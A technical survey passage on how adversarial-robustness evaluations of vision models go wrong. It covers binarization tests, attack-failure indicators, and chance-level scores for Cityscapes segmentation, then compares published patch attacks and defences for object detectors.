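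A pass also provides no evidence about the layer that the test removes. If a defence operates in the last layer, or combines the outputs of several layers as "Ensemble everything everywhere" does, the tester has to build a two-way version of that mechanism. Zimmermann and colleagues did so for error-correcting codes and the Max-Mahalanobis loss, but they expect it to be difficult or impossible for some designs, such as classifiers based on generative models. Some attacks also need changes, because one of AutoAttack's loss functions, for example, uses the third-highest class score, which a two-way classifier doesn't have.

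Even a hard, well-adapted test shows only that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example in a closely related model. The real defence may have others that are harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call passing the test a necessary condition and advise developers to design further tests around their own claims.

### Warning signs inside the attack

A low score on the binarization test does not show what is wrong with the attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) record what happens during an ordinary attack and link each symptom of failure to a fix.

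| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack returns a harmless image after passing through an adversarial one | Return the best image instead of the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
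| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on its changes | A different loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the program computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, and then

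V = min( (1/100) · Σᵢ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1 ).

The two noisy defences that Pintor and colleagues tested had average values of 0.41 and 1.00, and every other model was below 0.04, so the threshold of 0.1 easily separates the two groups. To detect incomplete optimisation, the program tracks the best loss so far and divides its improvement over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. If an attack lowers the loss from 4.0 to 1.0, and the last ten steps lower it from 1.3 to 1.0, the ratio is 0.3/3.0, or 10%. A ratio of 1% or more triggers the indicator. Pintor and colleagues set both thresholds using the defences on which they then demonstrated the method, so the results below do not test the thresholds independently.

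The order of the checks saves computing time. The tester first looks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images, since either would make a full attack pointless. After any repairs, the tester runs the full attack and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these appears but the attack still fails, the tester tries the unconstrained attack on ten images.

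Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). When they re-tested k-winners-take-all, a defence that passes on only the largest outputs of each layer, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

They re-tested seven defences on 100 images each. The table also gives the better result from two PGD variants in AutoAttack, which adjust their own step size but otherwise need no repairs.

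| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original | Automatic PGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
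| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one of its detectors) | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 3% |

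For four of the seven defences, the automatic attacks did about as well as the repaired ones. The repairs made a large difference when the defence was noisy or blocked the gradient. The original attack on the JPEG defence did not account for compression. It searched for the smallest change that would fool the undefended network, and compression can easily undo such a change. The repaired attack used BPDA to account for the compression and searched for a high-confidence error rather than the smallest change.

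The indicators can also persist after a repair to the attack. Two of them still appeared on k-winners-take-all when its robust accuracy was down to 9%, which suggests that this figure was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the robust accuracy of a version of the same defence to 0.16%.

No indicator appeared for an undefended network or for one adversarially trained model, which kept 48% accuracy. But the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of six other robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack that fails when unconstrained may still work well at 8/255. An unconstrained attack should always succeed, so something was wrong with it in that setting, but the earlier ten-step attack on a linear classifier also failed only at larger budgets. The finding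 is a good reason to try another loss on those six models, but it does not show that their scores are wrong.

The indicators can also miss a flawed attack. Judging by Ma and colleagues' results, the unconstrained-attack indicator would not have flagged a problem on their four models with imbalanced gradients, because PGD broke every image once the budget covered the full pixel range. The models' gradients were available and more PGD steps helped little, so the other indicators might well have missed the problem too. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

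### Automated screening in 2026

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes an open-source program that screens a model before a longer series of attacks. The paper, from April 2026, sets three signals for gradient masking, and the program flags a model if at least two exceed their thresholds:

- The average size of the loss gradient is above 0.1.
- White-box and black-box results differ by more than 0.15.
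- The gradient's sensitivity to slight noise is above 0.1.

A flag tells the program to change the mix of attacks and marks the result as unreliable. A separate measure, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, uses no attack at all. It takes the features that the last layer receives and compares the average distance between classes with the average spread within them:

RDI = (d_between − d_within) / d_between.

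Talluri tested the screening on ten CIFAR-10 models from *RobustBench*. The index ranked them in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, with only 3 of the 45 pairs reversed. That makes it a quick way to guess which models are more robust, but Talluri chose its cut-off values on the same ten models. The speed-up is also uncertain. Talluri reports that the index is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but the paper's timings for the largest network, 11.8 seconds against 5,420, would make it more than 450 times faster.

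The masking check is more concerning. It flagged two models, with average gradient sizes of 0.11 and 0.14, while the other eight ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The flagged models were the least robust of the ten, at 60.27% and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Talluri reports no stronger attack that lowers either figure, so there is no evidence that their gradients were masked. A less robust model may have larger gradients because small changes to the image affect it more.

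The gradient signal would also miss a common kind of masking, because it requires a value above 0.1, and rounding defences and overconfident models have gradients at or near zero. Pintor and colleagues' first indicator instead flags gradients that have vanished. The signal for differing white-box and black-box results could cause false alarms if it counts gaps in both directions, because a sound white-box attack often beats a transfer attack by far more than 15 points.

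Talluri does report a test on masked models, in which the full screening detected 11 of 12 "known-masking" configurations. However, the paper does not name them, and Talluri set the gradient threshold to detect at least 92% of these same configurations. In the abstract, Talluri says the screening was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That is a different claim, because the test on masked models does not measure how many sound models the screening would flag by mistake. If the two flagged *RobustBench* models are sound, the false-alarm rate on that set was 2 in 10. The screening therefore still needs a test on named defences that attackers have broken, with sound models for comparison and thresholds fixed in advance.

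The attacks that follow the screening are useful on their own because they cover several norms. The ten models' accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the most damaging norm than under L∞ changes alone. But the L∞ budgets stop at 0.3 and the grey-image check needs 0.5, so a user who wants a full sweep has to add the larger budgets.

### Planted tests and sweeps compared

The two methods need similar amounts of computation. If a backward pass through the network takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a 100-step PGD attack on one image is equivalent to about 300 forward passes, and a sweep over ten budgets to about 3,000. The binarization test takes about 1,700: 1,001 for the inner and planted images, 400 for random search and 300 for the attack. Training the small new layer and trying several difficulty levels add to this, and images are harder to process in batches because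 each has its own last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU-hours for their whole study, or roughly 190 per defence.

The sweep and the binarization test differ more in the access and effort they require. Anyone who can run the attack can run a sweep, and a reader can check a published sweep without access to the model. The binarization test requires access to the network's internal features and permission to replace its last layer, plus some design work if the defence is unusual.

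The table compares what the methods can find. Some entries come from the cases above, and others follow from how each method works.

| Fault | Sweep | Binarization test | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack gets stuck even at huge budgets | Finds it | Usually finds it | Find it |
| Noise weakens the attack equally at all budgets | Misses it | Finds it if hard enough | Find it if the loss is unstable |
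| Imbalanced gradients | Misses it | Found it in one of two cases | Probably miss it |
| The attack aims away from the predicted label | Can find it | Misses it | Probably miss it |
| The budget is far too small because of a units error | Finds it | Misses it | Miss it |
| The attack exceeds its budget | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |

A sweep could have caught the EMPIR mistake because, at the largest budget, the attack pushes every misclassified image into a different class. For some images that class is the correct one, so accuracy stays above zero. A sweep also reveals a units error. If the software expects pixel levels from 0 to 255 and the tester enters 8/255, the attack can change almost nothing, and the accuracy curve stays nearly flat up to a budget of 1. The binarization test could miss this error because it would draw its planted image with the same tiny budget, and a working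 attack could still find it.

An attack that exceeds its own limit, like the one in the first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere", can pass both a sweep and a planted test. In the sweep, accuracy would fall quickly, as if the defence were weak. In the planted test, the attack would reach the planted region more easily than one that stayed within the limit. Detecting this fault requires a separate check of the saved images.

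## Street-scene segmentation: robust models that were not robust

A driving system needs to locate the edge of the road and any pedestrians, so a single label for the whole photograph is not enough. Semantic segmentation instead labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard benchmark for street scenes. It contains 5,000 photographs taken from a car, mainly in German cities, with nearly every pixel labelled by hand. Models are scored on nineteen classes.

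The basic checks still work for segmentation, but they need a different score and chance level because a label map, unlike a classifier's answer, can be partly right.

### Two ways to score a label map

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly, so it mostly reflects the largest things in the picture. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020) found in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* that road, buildings and vegetation make up about 76% of the pixels in the Cityscapes training images. A model could therefore score about 76% on them without finding any cars or pedestrians.

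Mean intersection over union (mIoU) gives every class the same weight. For one class, let TP be the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses, all counted over the whole test set. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average over the classes. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrian pixels, and the model labels 800 pixels as pedestrian, 600 of them correctly. The IoU for pedestrians is 600 / (600 + 200 + 400) = 50%. The model that finds only road, buildings and vegetation scores at most 3/19, or 16%.

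### What a model can score on a blank image

With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey image, for which a deterministic model always returns the same label map. That map can still be partly right, because in photographs taken from a car the road is nearly always at the bottom and the buildings and sky are at the top. The chance level is therefore the score of the best fixed map, not one divided by the number of classes, which would be 5.3% for Cityscapes.

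For pixel accuracy, the best fixed map gives each position the label that is most common there. If s_p(c) is the share of test images with class c at position p, and there are P positions, then, leaving unlabelled pixels aside,

accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ (1/P) · Σ_p max over c of s_p(c).

Choi and colleagues give the shares for the whole image and for each third of its height:

| Part of the image | Road | Building | Vegetation | Car | Pavement |
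|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 36.9% | 22.8% | 15.9% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Upper third | 0.006% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| Middle third | 31.4% | 16.6% | 9.4% | 17.4% | 10.7% |
| Lower third | 87.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

A model that labels every pixel "road" gets 36.9% of the pixels right. Labelling the upper third "building" and the rest "road" gets about 54%, and choosing the best label for each position separately would do at least as well. On this dataset, a model can therefore exceed 50% pixel accuracy without any information about the image, so 50% under attack does not by itself show moderate robustness.

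The chance level for mIoU is much lower. Cordts and colleagues built a map from the most common training label at each position and scored it on the test images. Its IoU was 80.0% for road, 40.3% for buildings, 23.4% for cars, 22.1% for sky, 13.2% for pavement, 12.5% for vegetation and zero for the other 13 classes, including pedestrians and traffic signs. The mean over all 19 classes is 10.1%.

That figure is only an approximate ceiling, because choosing the most common label at each position maximises pixel accuracy rather than mIoU. A similar map built from rougher annotations scored 10.3%, and one designed to maximise mIoU might score slightly higher still. An easier and stricter test for a particular model is to run it once on the grey image and score the resulting map against all the test labels. An attack with a budget of 0.5 should never leave the model with a higher score than this.

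At ε = 1, the other end of the sweep, almost any classifier must score zero, but a segmentation model may not, because there may be no image that makes it wrong at every pixel. For example, a network that always labels the bottom row as road would get some of those pixels right at any budget. In practice, strong attacks bring pixel accuracy very close to zero, so a plateau well above zero still needs an explanation.

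### Why many pixels are harder to flip than one label

An attack on a classifier needs to change only one label, while an attack on a segmentation model must find a single altered image that changes 100,000 labels or more. The segmentation attack usually follows the gradient of the loss summed over all pixels, so each step is a compromise between them.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why the usual cross-entropy loss is a poor objective for attacking these models. If the model gives a pixel's true class probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. This size is 0.1 for a correct pixel with p = 0.9, but 0.99 for a pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01. If nine pixels in ten are already wrong in this way, they contribute about 99% of the total across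 all pixels. The attack then mostly makes wrong pixels more wrong, and the remaining correct ones hardly influence it.

The loss rises and no gradient is masked, but the loss is a poor guide to the number of wrong pixels, much as a combined loss was with imbalanced gradients.

### The first sweeps, in 2017

Early work on segmentation already used perturbation sweeps. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked undefended networks on Cityscapes and on PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday photographs labelled with 21 classes, including background. They used eight budgets from 0.25 to 32 pixel levels and reported how much of its clean IoU each network kept.

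Even attacks with the smallest budget lowered every network's IoU by at least 9% of its clean value. Perturbations this small usually disappear when the image is saved with whole-number colour values, so they matter more as a measurement than as a threat. With a budget of 32 levels, a single FGSM step left PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, with 2.5% of its clean IoU on Cityscapes but 27.9% on PASCAL VOC.

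On Cityscapes at high budgets, the one-step attack, FGSM, seemed to beat the iterative one. Arnab and colleagues called this unexpected and suspected a property of the dataset. By the standards of the later checklists, it is a sign that the iterative attack was too weak. That attack took at most 36 steps of one level each, barely enough to cover a budget of 32. Its task was also harder, because it pushed each pixel's prediction towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, while FGSM only had to make predictions wrong. The largest budget was a quarter of what it takes to turn any image grey, so the tests did not include a budget at which a high score would have been impossible.

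The same paper has an early example of a defence that fails under an adaptive attack. Random JPEG compression or blurring seemed to protect a network well on PASCAL VOC, but an attack using EOT with ten draws, and BPDA for the compression, removed most of that protection.

### Two Cityscapes models close to zero

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), a defence for segmentation. They also released a baseline trained with ordinary PGD. Both methods used training batches that were half adversarial images and half clean ones.

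Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked both models on Cityscapes with ε = 0.03. They also trained a version of the baseline on adversarial images only. Their strongest new attack, CIRA+, gives equal weight to raising the usual loss at the output and turning the network's internal features towards a random direction, which is almost certainly unrelated to the features of the original image. The table gives mIoU.

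| Training | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.64% | 0.42% |
| DDC-AT | 71.70% | 28.70% | 14.28% | 0.53% |
| PGD, half of each batch | 69.00% | 25.80% | 14.66% | 0.72% |
| PGD, whole batch | 42.47% | 19.01% | 11.32% | 13.79% |

Under PGD, even with 120 steps, both half-trained models looked more robust than the fully trained one. CIRA+ reversed the order and reduced both half-trained models' scores to almost zero. Only the fully trained model in the table has any real claim to robustness, but its score of 11.32% is barely above the 10.1% that a fixed map gets.

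Increasing the attack from six steps to 120 halved the score of both half-trained models, which was enough to cast doubt on the six-step result. A perturbation sweep would probably have revealed a problem too, but it would have been less useful. Six steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by at most 0.06, so the curve should flatten at budgets above that. At the tested budget of 0.03, though, six steps could already move a pixel value twice as far as needed. The plateau would have shown that the attack needed more steps, but even with 120 steps, PGD overestimated DDC-AT's mIoU by almost 14 points.

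Halmosi and Jelasity found a clearer warning in a second experiment, which used attacks with no limit on the size of the change to the image. These attacks look for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify 99% of the pixels. One of them, ALMAProx, failed on many images for the two half-trained models but succeeded on the fully trained ones. Such failure is one of the five signs of masked gradients, so a tester who had used ALMAProx would have had reason to distrust the evaluation. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half-clean batches teaches a network to obstruct particular attacks.

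### SEA: three losses and a shrinking budget

Croce and colleagues designed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) to deal with pixels that the model already misclassifies. It runs three attacks of 300 steps each and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

The first attack uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the true label. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches zero. In the example above, the gradient from a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 is now about 1.5 times as large as that from a misclassified one with p = 0.01, and the correct tenth of the pixels supplies about 14% of the total instead of 1%.

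The second attack keeps the cross-entropy loss but ignores every pixel that is already misclassified. This focuses the attack entirely on the pixels that are still classified correctly, but some of the ignored pixels may become correct again.

The third attack targets mIoU, which is awkward to attack directly because it depends on all the test images at once. A class's IoU cannot exceed the fraction of its pixels that the model classifies correctly, because false positives only enlarge the denominator. The attack therefore lowers the average of these fractions across classes by weighting each pixel by one over the size of its class. With the class sizes in Cityscapes, a pavement pixel would count about six times as much as a road pixel.

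All three start with a budget of 2ε for 90 steps, then use 1.5ε for another 90 and ε for the last 120. At each reduction, the program projects the altered image into the smaller budget and continues from there.

The next table compares SEA with two earlier segmentation attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, each with 300 steps. ADE20K is a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU.

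| Model | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 2/255 | 7.1% / 3.9% | 3.9% / 2.2% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 4.5% / 3.2% | 2.1% / 1.3% | 0% / 0% |
| New robust model, PASCAL VOC | 4/255 | 89.0% / 65.6% | 88.7% / 64.8% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
| New robust model, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 77.8% / 47.3% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
| New robust model, PASCAL VOC | 12/255 | 56.6% / 26.4% | 45.3% / 15.8% | 28.1% / 5.5% |
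| Two-step adversarial training, ADE20K | 1/255 | 18.3% / 4.4% | 9.9% / 2.2% | 0.8% / 0% |

A sweep over attack budgets could not have exposed the error on the new robust model. Its clean pixel accuracy is 92.7%, and under CosPGD it falls to 89.0%, 77.8% and 56.6% as the budget grows. This steady decline looks normal, but the last figure is 28.5 points too high. Croce and colleagues noticed the same problem while developing SEA. Their early attacks sometimes got stuck at the tested budget, whatever the loss, even though accuracy fell to zero once the budget was large enough. They reasonably concluded that the gradients were valid, but the attacks were still weak at the tested budget. Starting with a larger budget helped because the attack could build on what had worked there.

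For DDC-AT, the sweep does hint that SegPGD was too weak. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy under SegPGD only from 3.9% to 2.1%, while SEA had already lowered it to 0.2% at 2/255. Few testers would have worried that accuracy levelled off so close to zero.

The new robust model shows that adversarial training can work for segmentation. Croce and colleagues start from an already robust image classifier and then train the whole segmentation network on adversarial images. With only two attack steps per training image, the model kept 86.7% pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC under attack at 4/255, compared with 2.6% when the same training started from an ordinary classifier. However, SEA has no black-box component, so Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients.

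### Ten attacks on 22 models

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, subtitled "Trying Harder Pays Off", ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models and kept the most damaging result for each image. The ten included four from an earlier version of SEA, and the budget was about 8/255. These are the results for PSPNet on Cityscapes:

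| Training | Pixel accuracy, clean | Under attack | mIoU, clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 92.80% | 0.01% | 63.90% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half of each batch | 92.52% | 0.03% | 61.85% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD, half of each batch | 91.77% | 0.01% | 59.71% | 0.01% |
| PGD, whole batch | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
| SegPGD, whole batch | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

Every model trained on half-clean batches scored close to zero, on both datasets and with both network designs. The original SegPGD models were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the published code. The model in the fourth row has a pixel accuracy of 51.45%, below the 54% that a fixed map of buildings above road would score, but its mIoU of 16.37% is above the fixed map's 10.1%. Pixel accuracy alone would therefore be weak evidence of whether this model still responds to the image.

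In the original evaluations of DDC-AT and SegPGD training, the testers also cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked each tile separately, and averaged the predictions where tiles overlapped. The attacks did not account for the averaging, which tends to repair errors. The result also did not correspond to a single altered photograph, because a pixel in an overlap could change differently in each tile. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they used this procedure. A sweep over attack budgets would probably have missed the fault, because with a large enough budget each attack can make the predictions for its tile completely wrong, and averaging them does not repair them.

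The measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. For DDC-AT with DeepLabv3, another common network, the mIoU scores of individual images averaged 49.63% without an attack. An attack called DAG, run with small steps, lowered this average only to 45.29%, although it reduced an undefended network to 5.48%. A 200-step attack with plain cross-entropy and an adaptive step size reduced DDC-AT to 1.09%, and all ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%. A tester who ran only DAG would have overestimated DDC-AT's score under attack by about 45 points, even after confirming that DAG breaks the undefended model, which is one of the recommended checks.

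A robust model can have a high clean score, at least by the usual metrics. The robust model of Croce and colleagues lost less than one point of clean pixel accuracy compared with ordinary training and still kept 71.7% under SEA at 8/255. It is a counterexample to the rule of thumb, suggested by Halmosi and Jelasity, that a high clean score is another warning sign. The worthless defences in the table do fit that rule, since they kept far more of their clean mIoU than the others.

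### Robust for large objects, fragile for small ones

Halmosi and colleagues also found a weakness in the models of Croce and colleagues. On PASCAL VOC, the smaller of the two models they tested had an mIoU of 32.79% under the combined attack when they computed it the usual way, from pixel counts over the whole test set. When they computed mIoU for each image and then averaged, it was only 13.20%. Without an attack, the two figures were 72.09% and 74.07%.

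The gap arises because the usual count pools pixels from all the photographs, so large objects dominate it. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000, and an attack erases the small bird but leaves the large one intact. The IoU for birds is 90% (9,000/10,000) if the pixels are pooled, but 50% if it is computed for each photograph and then averaged. Halmosi and colleagues show predicted maps in which small birds disappeared and a large one was mostly preserved.

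They showed this bias on PASCAL VOC and did not test these models on Cityscapes. Their own fully adversarially trained models did slightly better under the image-by-image average. But the possible bias matters for driving, where a distant pedestrian may cover very few pixels. Cordts and colleagues anticipated the problem and defined a second version of IoU that gives small objects more weight. It weights each pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of the object the pixel belongs to. One of their baseline networks scored 77.1% for pedestrians on ordinary IoU and 55.9% on this version, without any attack.

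Plotting pixel accuracy or ordinary mIoU against the attack budget would not reveal the bias, because both curves can fall smoothly while the small objects disappear first. A tester who saves the label maps from each budget can plot separate curves for small and large objects with almost no extra work.

### SemSegBench

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers many more models with weaker attacks. Its segmentation part, SemSegBench, tested 76 trained models across four datasets, including Cityscapes, with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at 20 steps each. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, a conclusion that a stronger attack could not change.

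The scores above zero are less certain. Some large transformer-based models kept part of their performance under L2 attacks, and the paper describes them as robust to some extent. It argues that 20 steps are enough to compare models. But in Halmosi and Jelasity's Cityscapes results, PGD ranked the two half-trained models above the fully trained one with six steps and even with 120, while CIRA+ ranked them far below it. Twenty steps of three related attacks may therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

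The paper also observes that a budget of 8/255 is too strong for comparing models, because nearly all the scores are at the bottom of the scale. Smaller budgets would help. In 2017, Arnab and colleagues could distinguish between undefended networks with changes of one or two pixel levels, which a test at 8/255 alone leaves out.

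## Detecting signs and vehicles: patches, boxes and distances

A label map does not separate one parked car from the next or give the distance to either. Driving systems therefore also use object detectors, which return boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and models that output a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. Both need their own evaluation scores and chance levels. Attackers often target these models by putting a conspicuous pattern on part of the scene instead of changing every pixel slightly.

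### Average precision

A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object closely enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. The tester sorts the boxes from all test images by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over classes. Leaving aside the smoothing that some programs apply, for n real objects

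AP = (1/n) · Σ (precision at each correct box).

Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the sign the detector misses counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69%.

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. If the attack removes the second box, AP falls to 42%. An inventing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there. A phantom sign at the top of the list lowers AP to 44%, but one at the bottom leaves AP at 69%, even if the sign's confidence is high enough for the car to brake. AP is therefore an unreliable measure of inventing attacks. *DisPatch* (2025), a defence that redraws the image with a generative model, uses mAP for hiding attacks and the attack's success rate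 for inventing ones.

The chance level for AP is usually close to zero. A deterministic detector returns the same boxes every time it is shown the same grey image. If it returns one box, and that box matches the sign in 10 of 100 photographs that each contain one sign, precision and recall are both 10% and AP is about 1%. The chance level is higher when objects tend to appear in the same place. A fixed box in the middle of the lane might match the car ahead in 40% of frames, which would give an AP of about 16%.

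### Sweeping the size of a patch

An adversarial patch may have any colours but covers only part of the image, so its budget is its area. If the patch completely covers a stop sign, the attacker can print on it a picture of the trees behind the sign, which makes the photograph identical to one of the same place without a sign. A deterministic detector gives the same output for both photographs, so if it still reports a sign under the patch, it also raises a false alarm when there is no sign. Apart from such false alarms, a hiding attack must succeed once the patch covers the whole object.

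As with pixel changes, true robustness cannot rise with the budget, and a running minimum repairs a measured curve that does.

However, a blank sheet of paper also hides a sign if it covers it. A curve that falls to zero is therefore much weaker evidence of a working attack than in a sweep over pixel changes, and the tester needs a plain patch of the same size as a control. These made-up figures are the numbers of signs found out of 100:

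| Share of the sign covered | Plain patch | Working attack | Useless attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 10% | 94 | 60 | 93 |
| 30% | 80 | 25 | 79 |
| 60% | 35 | 5 | 34 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both attack curves fall smoothly to zero, but the useless pattern hides at most one sign more than plain paper does.

*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) builds this control into its success rate. If the detector YOLOv3 finds five objects with a white patch in the image and one with the adversarial patch, the attack scores 80%. In a sweep on eight images, patches narrower than 60 pixels never scored above 50%. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, scored over 90%, and larger ones did only slightly better. These scores depended on exact placement. A patch trained at the centre of the image scored 95% there but about 18% when moved by even one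 pixel, so a small error in pasting the patch could make an ineffective defence look strong. A patch trained at random positions scored 73.5%.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) used a patch of random noise as the control and accepted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the control than with the adversarial patch. An 11 cm patch reduced the confidence for a person to zero. At 16 cm, the test excluded plants and bottles because the control hid them too. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) used a screen on the back of a car. A screen covering 15% of the car's rear succeeded more than 90% of the time, and larger screens did little better.

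*ObjectSeeker* (2022), a defence with a mathematical guarantee, allows the attacker a patch covering 1% of the image. In the COCO collection of everyday photographs, 47.2% of objects are smaller than that. An attacker who can place the patch anywhere can completely cover most of these, so no defence could guarantee finding much more than half of the objects.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, exposed a weak evaluation of a defence called FNC by varying the patch size. FNC limits the strength of a network's internal features because patches tend to produce unusually strong ones. The sweep increased the patch's side from 0.2 to 0.3 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box of 100 × 300 pixels, the patch would grow from 13% to 30% of the area.

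With the smallest patch, AP was 37.30% without the defence and above 53% with it. With larger patches designed for the undefended detector, the defended detector's AP was above 60%. But patches designed against FNC became much more effective with size, and at the largest size the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. A tester who used only the patches designed for the undefended detector would have seen a nearly flat curve of AP against patch size, which is a reason to suspect the attack.

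Larger patches are awkward to carry, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed an adversarial pattern on a shirt and trousers. One set of clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.06% of images and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64%. In the digital tests, clothing with a random pattern left the undefended detector's AP at 88.52%, so the adversarial pattern caused the failure.

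A newer attack, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), sweeps through patch sizes automatically, enlarging the patch only when the search stops making progress. The paper reports 77.5% success with a median patch area of 8.3%. Recording the area needed for each image would give the whole curve of success rate against patch area from one run, as minimum-norm attacks do for pixel changes.

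### Eleven patch defences compared

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences with 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94 patches and pasted each into 1,000 images. In the hiding tests, every person in an image wore the patch. The table gives AP for people, averaged over the detectors, for the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. The lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and detector in the main test. The paper's text gives no figures for adaptive attacks, so the last column summarises its description.

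| Defence | What it does | No patch | Patch, mean | Patch, lowest | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.70% | 30.74% | – | – |
| NutNet | Masks areas that a network trained on clean images cannot rebuild | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Masks areas unlike their surroundings | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a second detector | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% | Affected |
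| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% | Easily bypassed |
| Adyolo | Teaches a detector a "patch" class | 92.69% | 63.12% | 26.59% | Affected |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Repaints areas with very irregular detail | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% | Little affected |
| Zmask | Masks areas with abnormal internal features | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% | Little affected |
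| DIFFender | Finds and repaints patches with a diffusion model | 86.55% | 56.23% | 11.98% | Less affected than NutNet |

The three best defences score almost the same on average, but only NutNet, which takes 0.07 seconds per image, could plausibly keep up with a camera. PAD takes about 32 seconds per image.

In a supplement, Zheng and colleagues report that a patch called AdvCloak, which they left out of the main comparison, reduced SAC's score to 4.17%. Another, AdvTshirt, reduced Adyolo's to 8.19%. These figures should replace 20.62% and 26.59% as the lowest scores in the study.

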